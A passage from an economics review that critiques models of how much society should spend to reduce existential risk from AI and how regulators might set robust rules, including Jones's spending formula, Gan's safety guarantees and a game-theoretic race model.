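Jones points out that spending stays above 5% of GDP in every row, but each row changes only one input. If the initial risk is 0.5% and only 20% of it is removable, aW falls to 0.85 and the planner spends nothing, even though either change alone leaves spending at 5.9% or more.

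In this model, spending rises with the initial risk and with the value of life, whatever formula links spending to risk, because an increase in either makes each extra dollar of safety worth more without changing its cost. The result for the initial risk assumes that a larger risk is no harder to remove. Only the product φδ₀ enters the rule, so if the worlds with the highest risk are also the ones where nobody knows what to do about it, φ could fall by more than δ₀ rises, and the planner would spend less in the more dangerous world.

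Making spending more effective can raise or lower the optimal amount. As the effectiveness parameter ξ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, optimal spending goes from 7.2% to 15.8% and back down to 12.5%. Some rise and fall is inevitable, because the planner would spend nothing if money had no effect and only one dollar if that dollar could remove the whole risk. In Jones's formula, spending peaks when it eliminates 63% of the removable risk (1 − 1/e, where a × s = 1), whatever the curvature of utility. His baseline eliminates 67%, which puts it almost exactly at the peak. With the other inputs at baseline, the highest spending that any value of ξ can produce is 15.9%, at ξ = 0.47. The remaining risk always falls as money becomes more effective.

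Curvature (γ) moved the cutoffs in the adoption model from 2% to 35%, but it has little effect on spending here. The planner spends 19% of GDP with γ at 0.5 and about 14% with γ at 3. Curvature does not affect whether the planner spends anything, because γ enters the rule only through (1 − s)^γ, which is 1 when s is zero. Jones can therefore fix γ at 2 in this paper without much harm, provided the value of a remaining life stays the same.

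A γ of 2 may be too high. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides by Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (dated 2023, which cannot be correct), collects studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise. When income rises by 1%, the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5% to 1%, which implies a γ of 0.3 to 0.8. This is the direct test of curvature needed for the stopping rule in Jones's first AI model, and it gives values lower than any that Jones uses.

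### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

The 15.8% figure has a problem with its units. The planner spends that share of GDP every year for ten years, which adds up to 1.58 years' GDP. But eliminating all the removable risk is worth only 0.61 of a year's GDP, so the planner spends more than twice that amount to remove two thirds of the risk.

The mismatch arises because the effect of the spending accumulates over ten years in the term e^(−as), while the model counts the cost for only one. Jones's August 2025 slides give the baseline as "Spending a year's GDP reduces risk from 1% to 0.75%". At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, which is less than a year's GDP of about $85,000 per person. As another check, setting the period to one year makes the units match, and the rule then gives zero spending with the other inputs at baseline.

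Jones's opening argument does not have this problem. He takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk and spreads it over two decades, which gives about 5% of GDP a year. But this figure holds only if the spending removes the entire risk.

Counting the cost of every year divides the right side of the rule by T. With a ten-year period, this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The baseline value falls from 4.2 to 0.42, and the planner spends nothing. The planner would spend 15.8% of GDP a year if the initial risk were 10%.

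| Initial risk | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 6.9% |

*Best spending as a share of GDP a year for ten years, counting the cost of all ten. Calculated from Jones's equations with half of the risk removable.*

Large spending can still be justified after the correction, but the conditions for it change. If the risk is 1%, which Jones chose as a conservative figure, the spending has to be extremely effective. His middle value for effectiveness is enough if the risk is 5%, the lower of the two medians he cites from the survey of AI researchers.

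Jones's formula puts a ceiling on optimal safety spending that holds however effective the spending is. The optimal total over the whole period is at most log(bW)/b, where b = −log(1 − ξ). That expression is largest when bW = e, so the total can't exceed W/e. Information security has the same ceiling. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss it protects against. With a 1% risk, half of it removable, Jones's ceiling is 22% of one year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years. If all of the risk is removable, it is 4.5% a year. Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so this bound is more useful than the 15.8% estimate, which depends on that effectiveness.

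### Ten million draws

Jones also solves the model 10 million times, drawing each input uniformly at random from a range. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

| Simulation | Mean spending | Draws with no spending | Draws with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
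| Baseline | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

A third of the input combinations in his own ranges reverse his main result, so it isn't robust in the sense of holding for every plausible combination, although he presents the simulations as an illustration of its robustness. The simulations show that spending at least 1% of GDP is best in about two thirds of cases if one accepts his prior, meaning the probabilities that a modeller assigns to the inputs before seeing any evidence on them.

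In the baseline simulation, 98.2% of draws justify either no spending or spending at least 1% of GDP. With the other inputs at baseline, raising the initial risk from 0.24% to 0.26% raises the justified spending from zero to 1% of GDP. The simulation therefore mostly measures how often the inputs fall on one side of the line aW = 1, which depends on how the modeller distributes probability across the inputs' possible values.

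For the initial risk alone, if every value in Jones's range of 0 to 2% is equally likely, the risk falls below 0.24% only 12% of the time. But estimates of this risk go down to LeCun's 0.01% or less, and Growiec and Prettner list superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at prediction, at 0.38%. To reflect this spread, a modeller might give equal weight to equal ratios, so that a risk between 0.01% and 0.1% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. With such a prior from 0.01% to 2%, the risk is below 0.24% about 60% of the time, so the planner spends nothing in most draws even though the range is nearly the same as Jones's.

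A planner who doesn't know the risk has to pick one level of spending for all the draws. Expected welfare is linear in the initial risk, so the planner should base spending on the mean risk rather than count draws. For the even spread, the mean is 1%, and Jones's equation gives spending of 15.8% of GDP. For the spread by ratios, the mean is 0.38%, and the equation gives 5.2%. Spending nothing is best in 60% of the draws spread by ratios, but the planner should still spend because the lives saved in the dangerous cases are worth more than the money wasted in the safe ones.

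The mean of 8.1% averages the choices of planners who each know their own inputs exactly, so it isn't the right budget either. A single planner facing all of Jones's baseline uncertainty would spend just over 10% of GDP. Counting the full cost of the spending lowers these amounts sharply. Spending nothing is then best in roughly 85% of the baseline draws, and the single planner also spends nothing. If the initial risk ranges from 0 to 10%, spending nothing is best in about half the draws, and the single planner spends about 4% of GDP a year. The conclusion that society should spend at least 1% depends more on whether the range of initial risk ends at 2% or 10% than on anything else in the simulation.

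### What governments pay to prevent extinction

The $10 million value of life comes from traffic, workplace and pollution rules, where the danger is to a few people at a time. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compared it with what the United States spends on asteroid defence to avert a disaster that could kill everyone.

She estimates that without any defence, the chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States, or to a substantial part of it, is about 2.4 in a million per year. In 2022 a NASA mission called DART changed the path of a harmless asteroid, and she guesses that this work has halved the risk. Over ten years, that would reduce the risk by 1.2 in 100,000 and save about 4,100 expected lives in a US population of 340 million. On a generous count, the programme cost $3 billion, so the government paid around $750,000 per expected life saved, a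 tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life with 30 years left.

Putting Chevalier's figure into Jones's baseline lowers aW from 4.2 to 0.42, and the planner spends nothing. The figure is rough, as she says. It assumes that each dollar of asteroid defence bought the same reduction in risk, and it treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as though it killed the whole population. Leaving out those smaller strikes raises the figure to about $1.2 million, but the planner in Jones's baseline still spends nothing unless it is at least $1.8 million. Counting more than ten years of protection would lower the figure again.

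The value of life and the initial risk affect the rule only through their product, so neither alone determines how much to spend. If the risk is 10% instead of 1%, Jones's equation with Chevalier's value of life again gives exactly 15.8%. If the cost of all ten years is also counted, her value justifies spending only when the risk is above 24%.

A budget is also a doubtful guide to what people value. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all, yet Congress ordered a search for dangerous asteroids in 2005 and left it largely unfunded for years. She suggests two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be unable to judge whether spending on a very small probability is adequate. If the second is right, the $750,000 figure results from a failure of public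 attention, and a planner has no reason to copy it. Chevalier doesn't favour either explanation, and she calls Jones's core conclusion, that society should be investing significantly more, seemingly "incontrovertible". Jones's figure is what the government should pay if each life counts as it does in a traffic rule, whereas hers is based on current spending.

She also points out that a country that spends on preventing extinction protects everybody, so other countries can wait for it to act. She estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States, and that other countries spend almost nothing. Jones doesn't say which government his planner represents. If his effectiveness figure refers to world GDP, then in his equation a country acting alone would spend 1.5% of its GDP if it produced a quarter of world output, and nothing if it produced a fifth.

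### Willingness to pay without a price for results

Growiec and Prettner reach much larger numbers by asking what share of its consumption society would give up forever to be certain of surviving an AI takeover. With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction a century after the takeover.

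Giving up 87.5% of consumption is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. It divides consumption by eight, but at 30% growth consumption returns to its original level in seven years. The planner is accepting a seven-year delay in a growth explosion in order to survive it.

They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". Their calculation supports a weaker claim, because it has no counterpart to ξ and assumes that the payment removes the risk completely. Willingness to pay sets an upper limit on a sensible budget, but Jones's zero-spending condition shows that the best budget can be zero even when willingness to pay is high, if the money achieves little.

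Growiec and Prettner restrict these calculations to log utility because with γ above 1 their planner would pay almost everything, or refuse to build the AI. In their adoption model with γ = 1.5, the planner tolerates a one-time extinction risk of only 0.28% (one passage misprints this as 0.0028%), whereas Jones's formula gives about 10% for the same curvature and slower growth. The gap comes mainly from how highly each model values life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years' consumption with log utility, some 430 years' with γ = 1.5, and 47,000 years' with γ = 2. The figure for γ = 1.5 would put the value of an American life at several hundred million dollars. Nobody pays that much for safety, so the near-total aversion to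 risk that they find above γ = 1 comes more from where they set utility to zero than from curvature.

They also find that more danger can mean less spending on safety. A constant hazard of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, acts like a higher discount rate because it makes people less likely to be alive to enjoy the future. In their results, a planner who discounts at 3% a year and faces an unrelated hazard of 2% behaves like one who discounts at 5%. The share of consumption this planner would give up to avoid extinction a century after takeover drops from 92% to 27%. Similarly, in Jones's model, a 50% chance of some other catastrophe ending humanity in the same decade would halve W and cut spending from 15.8% to 8.3%. Spending against a risk therefore rises with that risk and falls as other risks rise. A planner who expects AI to bring a new danger of the same size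 every decade also has less reason to spend on surviving the first.

None of these figures relies on the welfare of future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly find, as Jones reports, that ordinary cost–benefit analysis can justify large spending against existential risk even with no weight on people not yet born. Whether this holds at a risk of 1% depends on how one counts the cost. With every year's cost included, Jones's purely selfish planner spends nothing in the baseline. If the planner also counts one future generation, which Jones assumes triples the value at stake, spending is 2.7% of GDP a year. At a risk of 5%, self-interest alone is enough to justify spending.

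### What the money would buy

Jones opens his paper with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. An earlier paper by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. Jones admits that nobody has shown the 4% was the right amount.

Lashkari objects to the comparison because everybody knew what the pandemic money was for. Staying at home had a measurable cost and prevented identifiable deaths, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what investing against it would involve. He also offers climate change as a comparison. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing climate change, which has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters than AI risk.

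He also doubts that the planner can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI, because most published proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop the technology. Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, his report on the conference where Jones presented the paper. He writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, "spending" mostly means giving up growth, which Jones's model holds fixed. The cost of a delay can easily be expressed as a share of GDP. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, postponing it by about six weeks leaves GDP 1% lower than it would have been. A budget of 1% of GDP could therefore pay for research or a short delay, but the model can't be used to determine which would remove more risk.

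Lashkari also raises ambiguity aversion, the reluctance to act on probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely. A planner who assumes the worst probability in a range would use 2% from Jones's range of 0 to 2% and spend 23.2% of GDP. Despite his doubts, Lashkari concludes that economists should not abandon important problems for lack of data.

### One per cent as a rough guide

The best argument for producing a number anyway is that governments will spend some amount, and the amount they spend now is tiny. A legislature has to enter a figure in its budget, and a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, which Jones suggests, needs a rate. Jones is unsure of the exact figure. At the end of his August 2025 slides, he wrote that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. By January 2026 he had returned to at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year, according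 to Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," he said in the article, but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The claim that spending should rise is easier to defend than the recommended level. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. That figure is old, but even if spending has grown a hundredfold since then, it would be $5 billion, about a sixtieth of 1% of American GDP. Actual spending is so far below the recommended level that it should still rise even if the recommendation is ten times too high.

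An error about how effectively spending reduces the risk could change the recommended budget, since the best budget may be zero. It helps to ask whether an additional sum is worth spending instead of trying to find the best total. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending another $100 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. With Chevalier's value of life, the required reduction is 0.04 percentage points.

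Jones's baseline doesn't meet even the easier of these conditions, because in his formula the first $100 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points. But no data support the formula at low levels of spending, and it ignores the possibility that the first billions go to unusually cheap and effective measures, which seems likely in a field that has had so little money. Anyone who accepts the 1% figure is relying on that possibility, or on an initial risk well above 1%. A funder can at least ask whether a particular proposal would lower the risk by 1 in 34,000 for every $100 billion it costs, whereas no one can say how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove.

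## Rules that must work across a range of inputs

A regulator who is unsure of an input's value can average over many values, as Jones's simulations do, or rely on conclusions whose direction is the same at all of them. The regulator can also choose a rule that performs acceptably at every value the evidence doesn't rule out. This requires a range for the input but not probabilities for the values within it.

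In *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, Manski defines the two best-known criteria for choosing such a rule. Under the worst-case criterion, or maximin, the planner chooses the action whose worst possible result is best. Under the minimax-regret criterion, the planner compares each action with the best action for each possible set of circumstances, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

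Jones's adoption model shows how they differ. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI if people survive. Suppose the one-time risk of extinction is either 1% or 8%, and nobody can say how likely each is.

| | Value if the risk is 1% | Value if the risk is 8% | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI | 338.3 | 314.3 | 314.3 | 10.7 |
| Refuse it | 325 | 325 | 325 | 13.3 |

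The worst-case planner refuses, because the worst outcome is 325 under refusal and 314.3 under adoption. The minimax-regret planner adopts, because wrongly adopting would lose 10.7, less than the 13.3 lost by wrongly refusing.

Both planners still act on a single value for the risk. In a yes-or-no choice like this one, the worst-case planner acts as if the risk were at the top of the range, and the minimax-regret planner acts as if it were at the midpoint. The midpoint here is 4.5%, just below the model's cutoff of 4.9%. If the range ran from LeCun's 0.01% to Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the midpoint would be about 50%, and both planners would refuse even with log utility.

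### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan sets a simpler task than ranking actions. His regulator makes two promises about frontier AI and looks for a rule that keeps both for every possible value of the productivity of safety research. This doesn't require the planner's usual inputs, such as the curvature of utility and the value of life.

The first promise is to limit the hazard of catastrophe. In Gan's numerical scenario, the limit is 4.9% a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each. The second promise is that no milestone in AI capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so it may take at most 30 months.

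In the model, a single lab represents the frontier and divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. At the productivity Gan calls "fitted", a month of safety research using the lab's normal 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He derives this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of independent safety assessments would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. He represents that system as a 12-month pause.

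Whether the promises are compatible depends on how long the necessary learning takes. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. Held for a month, this one gives a 94% chance of catastrophe.) That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, it uses 20 times the normal amount but learns only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. At that speed, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes 17.2 months.

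In general, the time T that development takes must satisfy

T ≥ log(λ_final/λ_max) / (a × r),

where λ_final is the final model's state hazard without safety knowledge, λ_max is the ceiling, r is the fastest possible rate of learning at the fitted productivity, and a is actual productivity relative to the fitted value. In the scenario, the right side is 17.2/a months. It exceeds the 30 months available if a is below 0.57, and then no rule can keep both promises. At half the fitted productivity, for example, learning alone would take more than 34 months.

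The next table shows how this limit changes with the two promises.

| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 6-month deadline | 12-month deadline | 24-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 4.9% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 9.8% | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

*Productivity below which no rule can keep both promises, relative to the fitted value. Calculated from Gan's formula.*

At the fitted productivity, halving the ceiling adds 2.9 months of learning whatever the starting ceiling, because knowledge reduces hazard proportionally. With a cap of 1% a month per company, the AI Futures Project's example, the limit is 0.64.

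### Learning before developing

The limit of 0.57 is generous, since it assumes that the lab spends every month on safety research and still finishes its models. To find out what is achievable, Gan constructs a policy called learn-then-replay. The lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the full-speed development path exactly a year late.

Growing compute makes this possible. The lab's compute quadruples during the year of learning, so one eighth of it now does the capability research that needed half of the original compute. The other seven eighths go to safety research.

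Learn-then-replay meets both guarantees when productivity is at least 0.69 of its fitted value. This threshold is above 0.57 mainly because transition risk doubles the final hazard at full pace and so requires one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any rule works.

If the productivity of safety research is 0.69 and the models are otherwise the same, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with roughly 88% at full speed. The full-speed benchmark's risk of 75% assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so comparing the policy with that benchmark understates its benefit.

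The policy deprives customers of 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and they get no services until month 30. Better evidence would allow the same guarantee with a much smaller loss. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could use a version with 7.5 months of initial learning, which reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%. At the fitted productivity, this version also leaves a risk of 8%.

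The two promises guarantee much less safety than this policy provides. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, so a lab could keep both promises and still face as much danger as in the full-speed benchmark. Gan points out that a limit on cumulative hazard would directly bound the probability of catastrophe.

A ceiling can even raise total risk if the lab can miss its deadline. Gan simulates a lab that slows down when necessary to obey the ceiling. At a quarter of the fitted research productivity, the lab falls 52 months behind, and the long exposure raises the risk from 75% to 95%. In the same case, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research would lower the risk by 15 percentage points and delay the lab by only a year. These figures assume that full speed carries a 75% risk regardless of research productivity. If the models' underlying danger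 is fixed instead, full speed at that productivity is almost certain to end in catastrophe, and the ceiling makes little difference.

### What Gan proves and what he illustrates

The formula for the minimum learning time is a theorem that holds however hazard rises with capability and however compute speeds up research, provided that learning has a maximum speed. A stricter ceiling therefore always raises the productivity a guarantee needs, and a longer deadline always lowers it. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, the regulator couldn't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. Gan also proves exactly when learn-then-replay works, again for general functions.

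The numbers 57, 17.2, 0.57 and 0.69, the 8% risk and the 13% loss of services all come from the scenario and are only as reliable as the judgments behind it.

When he refits the scenario to a slower takeoff, in which full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the limit for any rule falls from 0.57 to 0.50 and the limit for learn-then-replay falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The loss of five-year services is much less stable, rising from 13% to 43% because customers now wait 48 months.

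All but one of his comparisons keep their direction. The exception is the ceiling's effect on total risk at half the fitted productivity, which is an increase of 6.6 percentage points with the faster takeoff and a decrease of 0.3 points with the slower one.

Learn-then-replay also assumes that knowledge about early models continues to protect against later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the fitted value. In that case, no rule can work below 0.49, and nobody knows whether the promises are compatible between 0.49 and 1.07.

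### Whether lower risk changes the answer

Many experts would reject a 75% risk, so Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The limits of 0.57 and 0.69 don't change, because he lowers the ceiling along with the risk. The formula depends only on the ratio of the final hazard to the ceiling, which stays the same when both fall by the same factor, so the design of the check guarantees this result.

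Gan says that keeping the original ceiling would be a much looser promise, and he doesn't study it. His formulas give the results below.

| Full-speed risk | Gan's rescaled ceiling, per month | Limits with the rescaled ceiling | Limits with the ceiling kept at 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.9% | 0.57 and 0.69 | 0.57 and 0.69 |
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.57 and 0.69 | 0.35 and 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.37% | 0.57 and 0.69 | 0.21 and 0.32 |
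| 5% | 0.18% | 0.57 and 0.69 | 0.11 and 0.21 |

*In each pair, the first figure is the limit for any rule and the second is the limit for learn-then-replay. The last column is calculated from Gan's formulas.*

With a fixed ceiling, someone who puts the full-speed risk at 10% needs less than half as much productivity as someone who puts it at 75%. If the full-speed risk is 5% and productivity is at its fitted value, even full-speed development stays under the ceiling.

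There is a case for rescaling the ceiling. Gan sets it so that a lab obeying it uses exactly the year of delay that the rival allows, so the ceiling measures how much safety a year can provide. A regulator who wants that much safety faces the same problem at any level of risk. But a law that named a figure, such as 1% a month per company, wouldn't automatically become stricter when experts became more optimistic.

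This way of choosing the ceiling also doesn't establish whether the ceiling is acceptable. A hazard of 4.9% a month is 59% a year. In Jones's first model, a planner offered 10% growth refuses to start the AI at any hazard above 1.7% a year, and would accept 59% only if AI made consumption grow by more than 350% a year. Deciding how high the ceiling should be therefore depends on the curvature of utility and the value of life, even though Gan's guarantee does not.

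### Speed limits for a firm that knows more

Regulators may also be unsure what a firm wants and what it knows about its technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works despite this uncertainty. In their model, a firm scales up a technology that may be good or bad and can't reverse the expansion. It learns both by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman, and by using the technology, as in Gans. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

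Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have expanded by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself, and revises it as evidence arrives. They prove that no tax, subsidy or other cap in their model has a better worst case.

Suppose, for example, that the technology is equally likely to bring society a gain of 10 or a loss of 8. The regulator knows nothing more, so she expects a gain of 1 and permits the technology. The firm would gain 20 if the technology is good and lose 8 if it is bad.

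If the firm has no better information, it goes ahead, and society's expected gain is 1. Suppose instead that the firm has run a test that puts the chance that the technology is good at either 10% or 90%. The firm stops after the bad result, because even a risk-loving firm would expect to lose, and society's expected gain rises to 4.1. The firm's private knowledge can only help society, because whenever bad news leads this firm to stop, society would want it to stop too.

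When the regulator is pessimistic, keeping the guarantee means forbidding some projects that society would expect to gain from. If the possible loss to society is 12 instead of 8, she expects a loss of 1 and forbids the technology. A firm whose test showed a 90% chance of success couldn't go ahead, although society would expect to gain 7.8. She can't relax the limit for firms that claim good test results, because a firm with a worthless test would make the same claim.

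Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of levels. It shows that among the rules with the best worst-case outcome, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. The others can reward the firm for expanding up to the limit, and she would want to remove that reward so that a firm with bad news is free to stop.

These theorems cover a different kind of uncertainty from Gan's. The regulator may know nothing about the firm's tests or its exact preferences, but she must start with a definite probability that the technology is dangerous. For AI, experts disagree about this input more than any other, and changing it changes the speed limit. The result also requires the firm to be more willing to take risks than society is. A firm that feared lawsuits more than society feared the harm might stop too early, and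 a cap wouldn't help. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limits to democratic debate.

### One expert or an average

In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) finds that a regulator's aim of averaging experts' beliefs can conflict with its aim of protecting against error. He opens with the problem of regulating AI when some experts expect medical advances and others fear extinction, but his theory is general and he doesn't calibrate it to AI.

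His planner adds up everyone's welfare but worries that everyone's beliefs may be wrong. Under his conditions, she adopts one person's belief rather than any average. If one expert puts the risk at zero and another at 20%, neither believes the average of 10%, and she regards it as a statistical artefact with less knowledge behind it than either expert's estimate. Averaging also produces weights that change with the policy under consideration, which makes the resulting belief very sensitive to policy outcomes. *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, the 2026 revision, keeps this result and says that averaging is possible only if people have different tastes and share some beliefs.

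This result contrasts with the spending model, where a planner who maximises expected welfare should act on the mean risk. But the result gives a regulator little practical guidance, because a regulator who followed a single expert on AI would have to defend that choice to all the other experts.

### Defending the edge of a range

Worst-case rules depend on which input values are considered possible, and people can disagree about that as strongly as they do about the best estimate. One extreme value can determine the result. In Gan's model, for example, if the regulator accepts that safety research might achieve nothing, she can't guarantee the ceiling. Manski accepts that the list of possible circumstances is subjective, but he argues that it isn't arbitrary, because theory and evidence can make some lists more credible than others. A planner who uses such a list still treats everything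 left off it as impossible.

Even so, an edge can be easier to defend than a best guess. Experts trying to agree on an average productivity must weigh every possible value, including very high ones that don't affect whether the promises are feasible. They can rule out low values with only evidence that productivity is higher. If safety methods developed on weak models repeatedly worked on much stronger ones, experts could reject a productivity near zero while still disagreeing about the average. The consequences of a mistake are also clear in advance. A regulator who sets the edge too low makes customers give up more services than necessary, and one who sets it too high may break a promise.

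How much this helps depends on how far the edge is from the value at which the conclusion changes. In Gan's scenario, no rule works if a month of safety research at the normal share of compute removes less than 4.8% of later hazard, and learn-then-replay works if it removes at least 5.8%. Crude evidence could settle whether a rule works if it put the figure above 20%, but evidence that put it near 5% would have to be extremely precise. The regulator would also have to defend an edge for how well knowledge carries over to stronger models, since the 5.8% threshold rises to 8.8% if half the knowledge is lost.

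## Assumptions that the models share

Some of the conclusions so far come from more than one model. In both of Jones's AI models, greater curvature lowers the acceptable risk. In both Bostrom's and Houlden's models, faster safety progress can either lengthen or shorten the best delay. How strongly this agreement supports the conclusions depends on why the models give the same results.

### When agreement counts as evidence

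In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins defended checking a result by deriving it from several different models. Every model simplifies, but if models with different simplifications give the same result, the simplifications are probably not responsible for it. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Bycroft, 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the models are rarely independent. Suppose that five models each have a 30% chance of giving the wrong sign. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about one time in 400. If the errors all come from one shared assumption, all five will be wrong 30% of the time, and the other four models add no evidence to the first. They also objected that this method is meant to confirm a claim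 about the world without observing it.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied to them in *Robustness Analysis*. On his account, the modeller identifies the structure that the agreeing models share and concludes that if this structure is present and nothing interferes, the result follows. Agreement among the models supports this conditional, but only observation can show whether the structure is present. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni made a related case for economics. They distinguished assumptions that describe a mechanism from those that economists add to make the mathematics manageable, and argued that only the second kind has to vary independently for agreement to be informative. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2006) goes a little further, calling the method "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

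The growth–risk models are closely related. Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper extends Jones's 2016 paper, and both value lives using a method that Sherwin Rosen and a few other economists had developed. Jones's 2023 paper thanks Houlden, Trammell and Gans, who have all written about the trade-off between growth and risk. Gan takes his condition for the value of an extra month from Binder and Bostrom. Most of these economists also use the same utility formula, and several base the value of life on the same $10 million figure. Growiec and Prettner keep the formula but move its zero point, and that change alone gives a far lower cutoff.

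The models assume constant 10% growth for convenience, and the hazard's effect has the same sign without that assumption. Five other assumptions are part of the models' mechanism, and varying the growth rate does not test them: that there is one planner, that extinction is as bad as the deaths it causes, that everyone shares the gains, that growth and danger are unrelated, and that a catastrophe leaves no survivors.

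### Rivals instead of a planner

Suppose two equally large countries each face Jones's adoption decision, with γ = 2 and 10% growth. Each country values its future at 325 without AI and, if people survive, at 341.7 with it. Each gains only from its own AI, but extinction would kill everyone in both countries.

If each country's AI carries its own 4% risk, each country will adopt AI regardless of what the other does, because 4% is below the cutoff of 4.9%. The chance of surviving both systems is 92%, so each country gets an expected 315, less than if both had refused. A planner acting for both countries would refuse any risk above about 2.5% per system.

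Now suppose the danger comes from the technology itself, so a second AI adds nothing to it. If one country adopts AI, the other is better off adopting too, even at a 90% risk, because refusing gives it no protection. If one country refuses, the other is better off refusing too at any risk above 4.9%. So both countries might adopt or both might refuse, depending on what each expects the other to do.

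Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies this second case. The paper, first drafted in December 2025, is about what Tan calls the "suicide region". Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The one who deploys first pays an investment cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, leading is better than following if

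πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving V > I/π. With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 90%, a player would rather lead than follow for any prize V above 1.1. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 12.2, and a planner who counts both players' losses would require a prize above 23.3. The players therefore race at an expected loss when the prize is between 1.1 and 12.2. If the loss from a catastrophe is ten times as large, a player still prefers to lead for any prize above 1.1, but the prize must be above 112 for deploying to have a positive expected payoff.

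Tan's conclusion that the scale of the disaster doesn't deter anyone is too strong, because the comparison leaves out the case in which neither player deploys. Each player's payoff is then zero, which is better than an expected loss, so mutual restraint is also stable if each player expects the other to hold back. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that finds such cooperation, but replies that it describes the time before a race begins, and that in a race the rival's acceleration is the default. This reply assumes that the rival will accelerate, which is the point in dispute. The chance of catastrophe, unlike its scale, also remains in the condition V > I/π, though its effect is weak.

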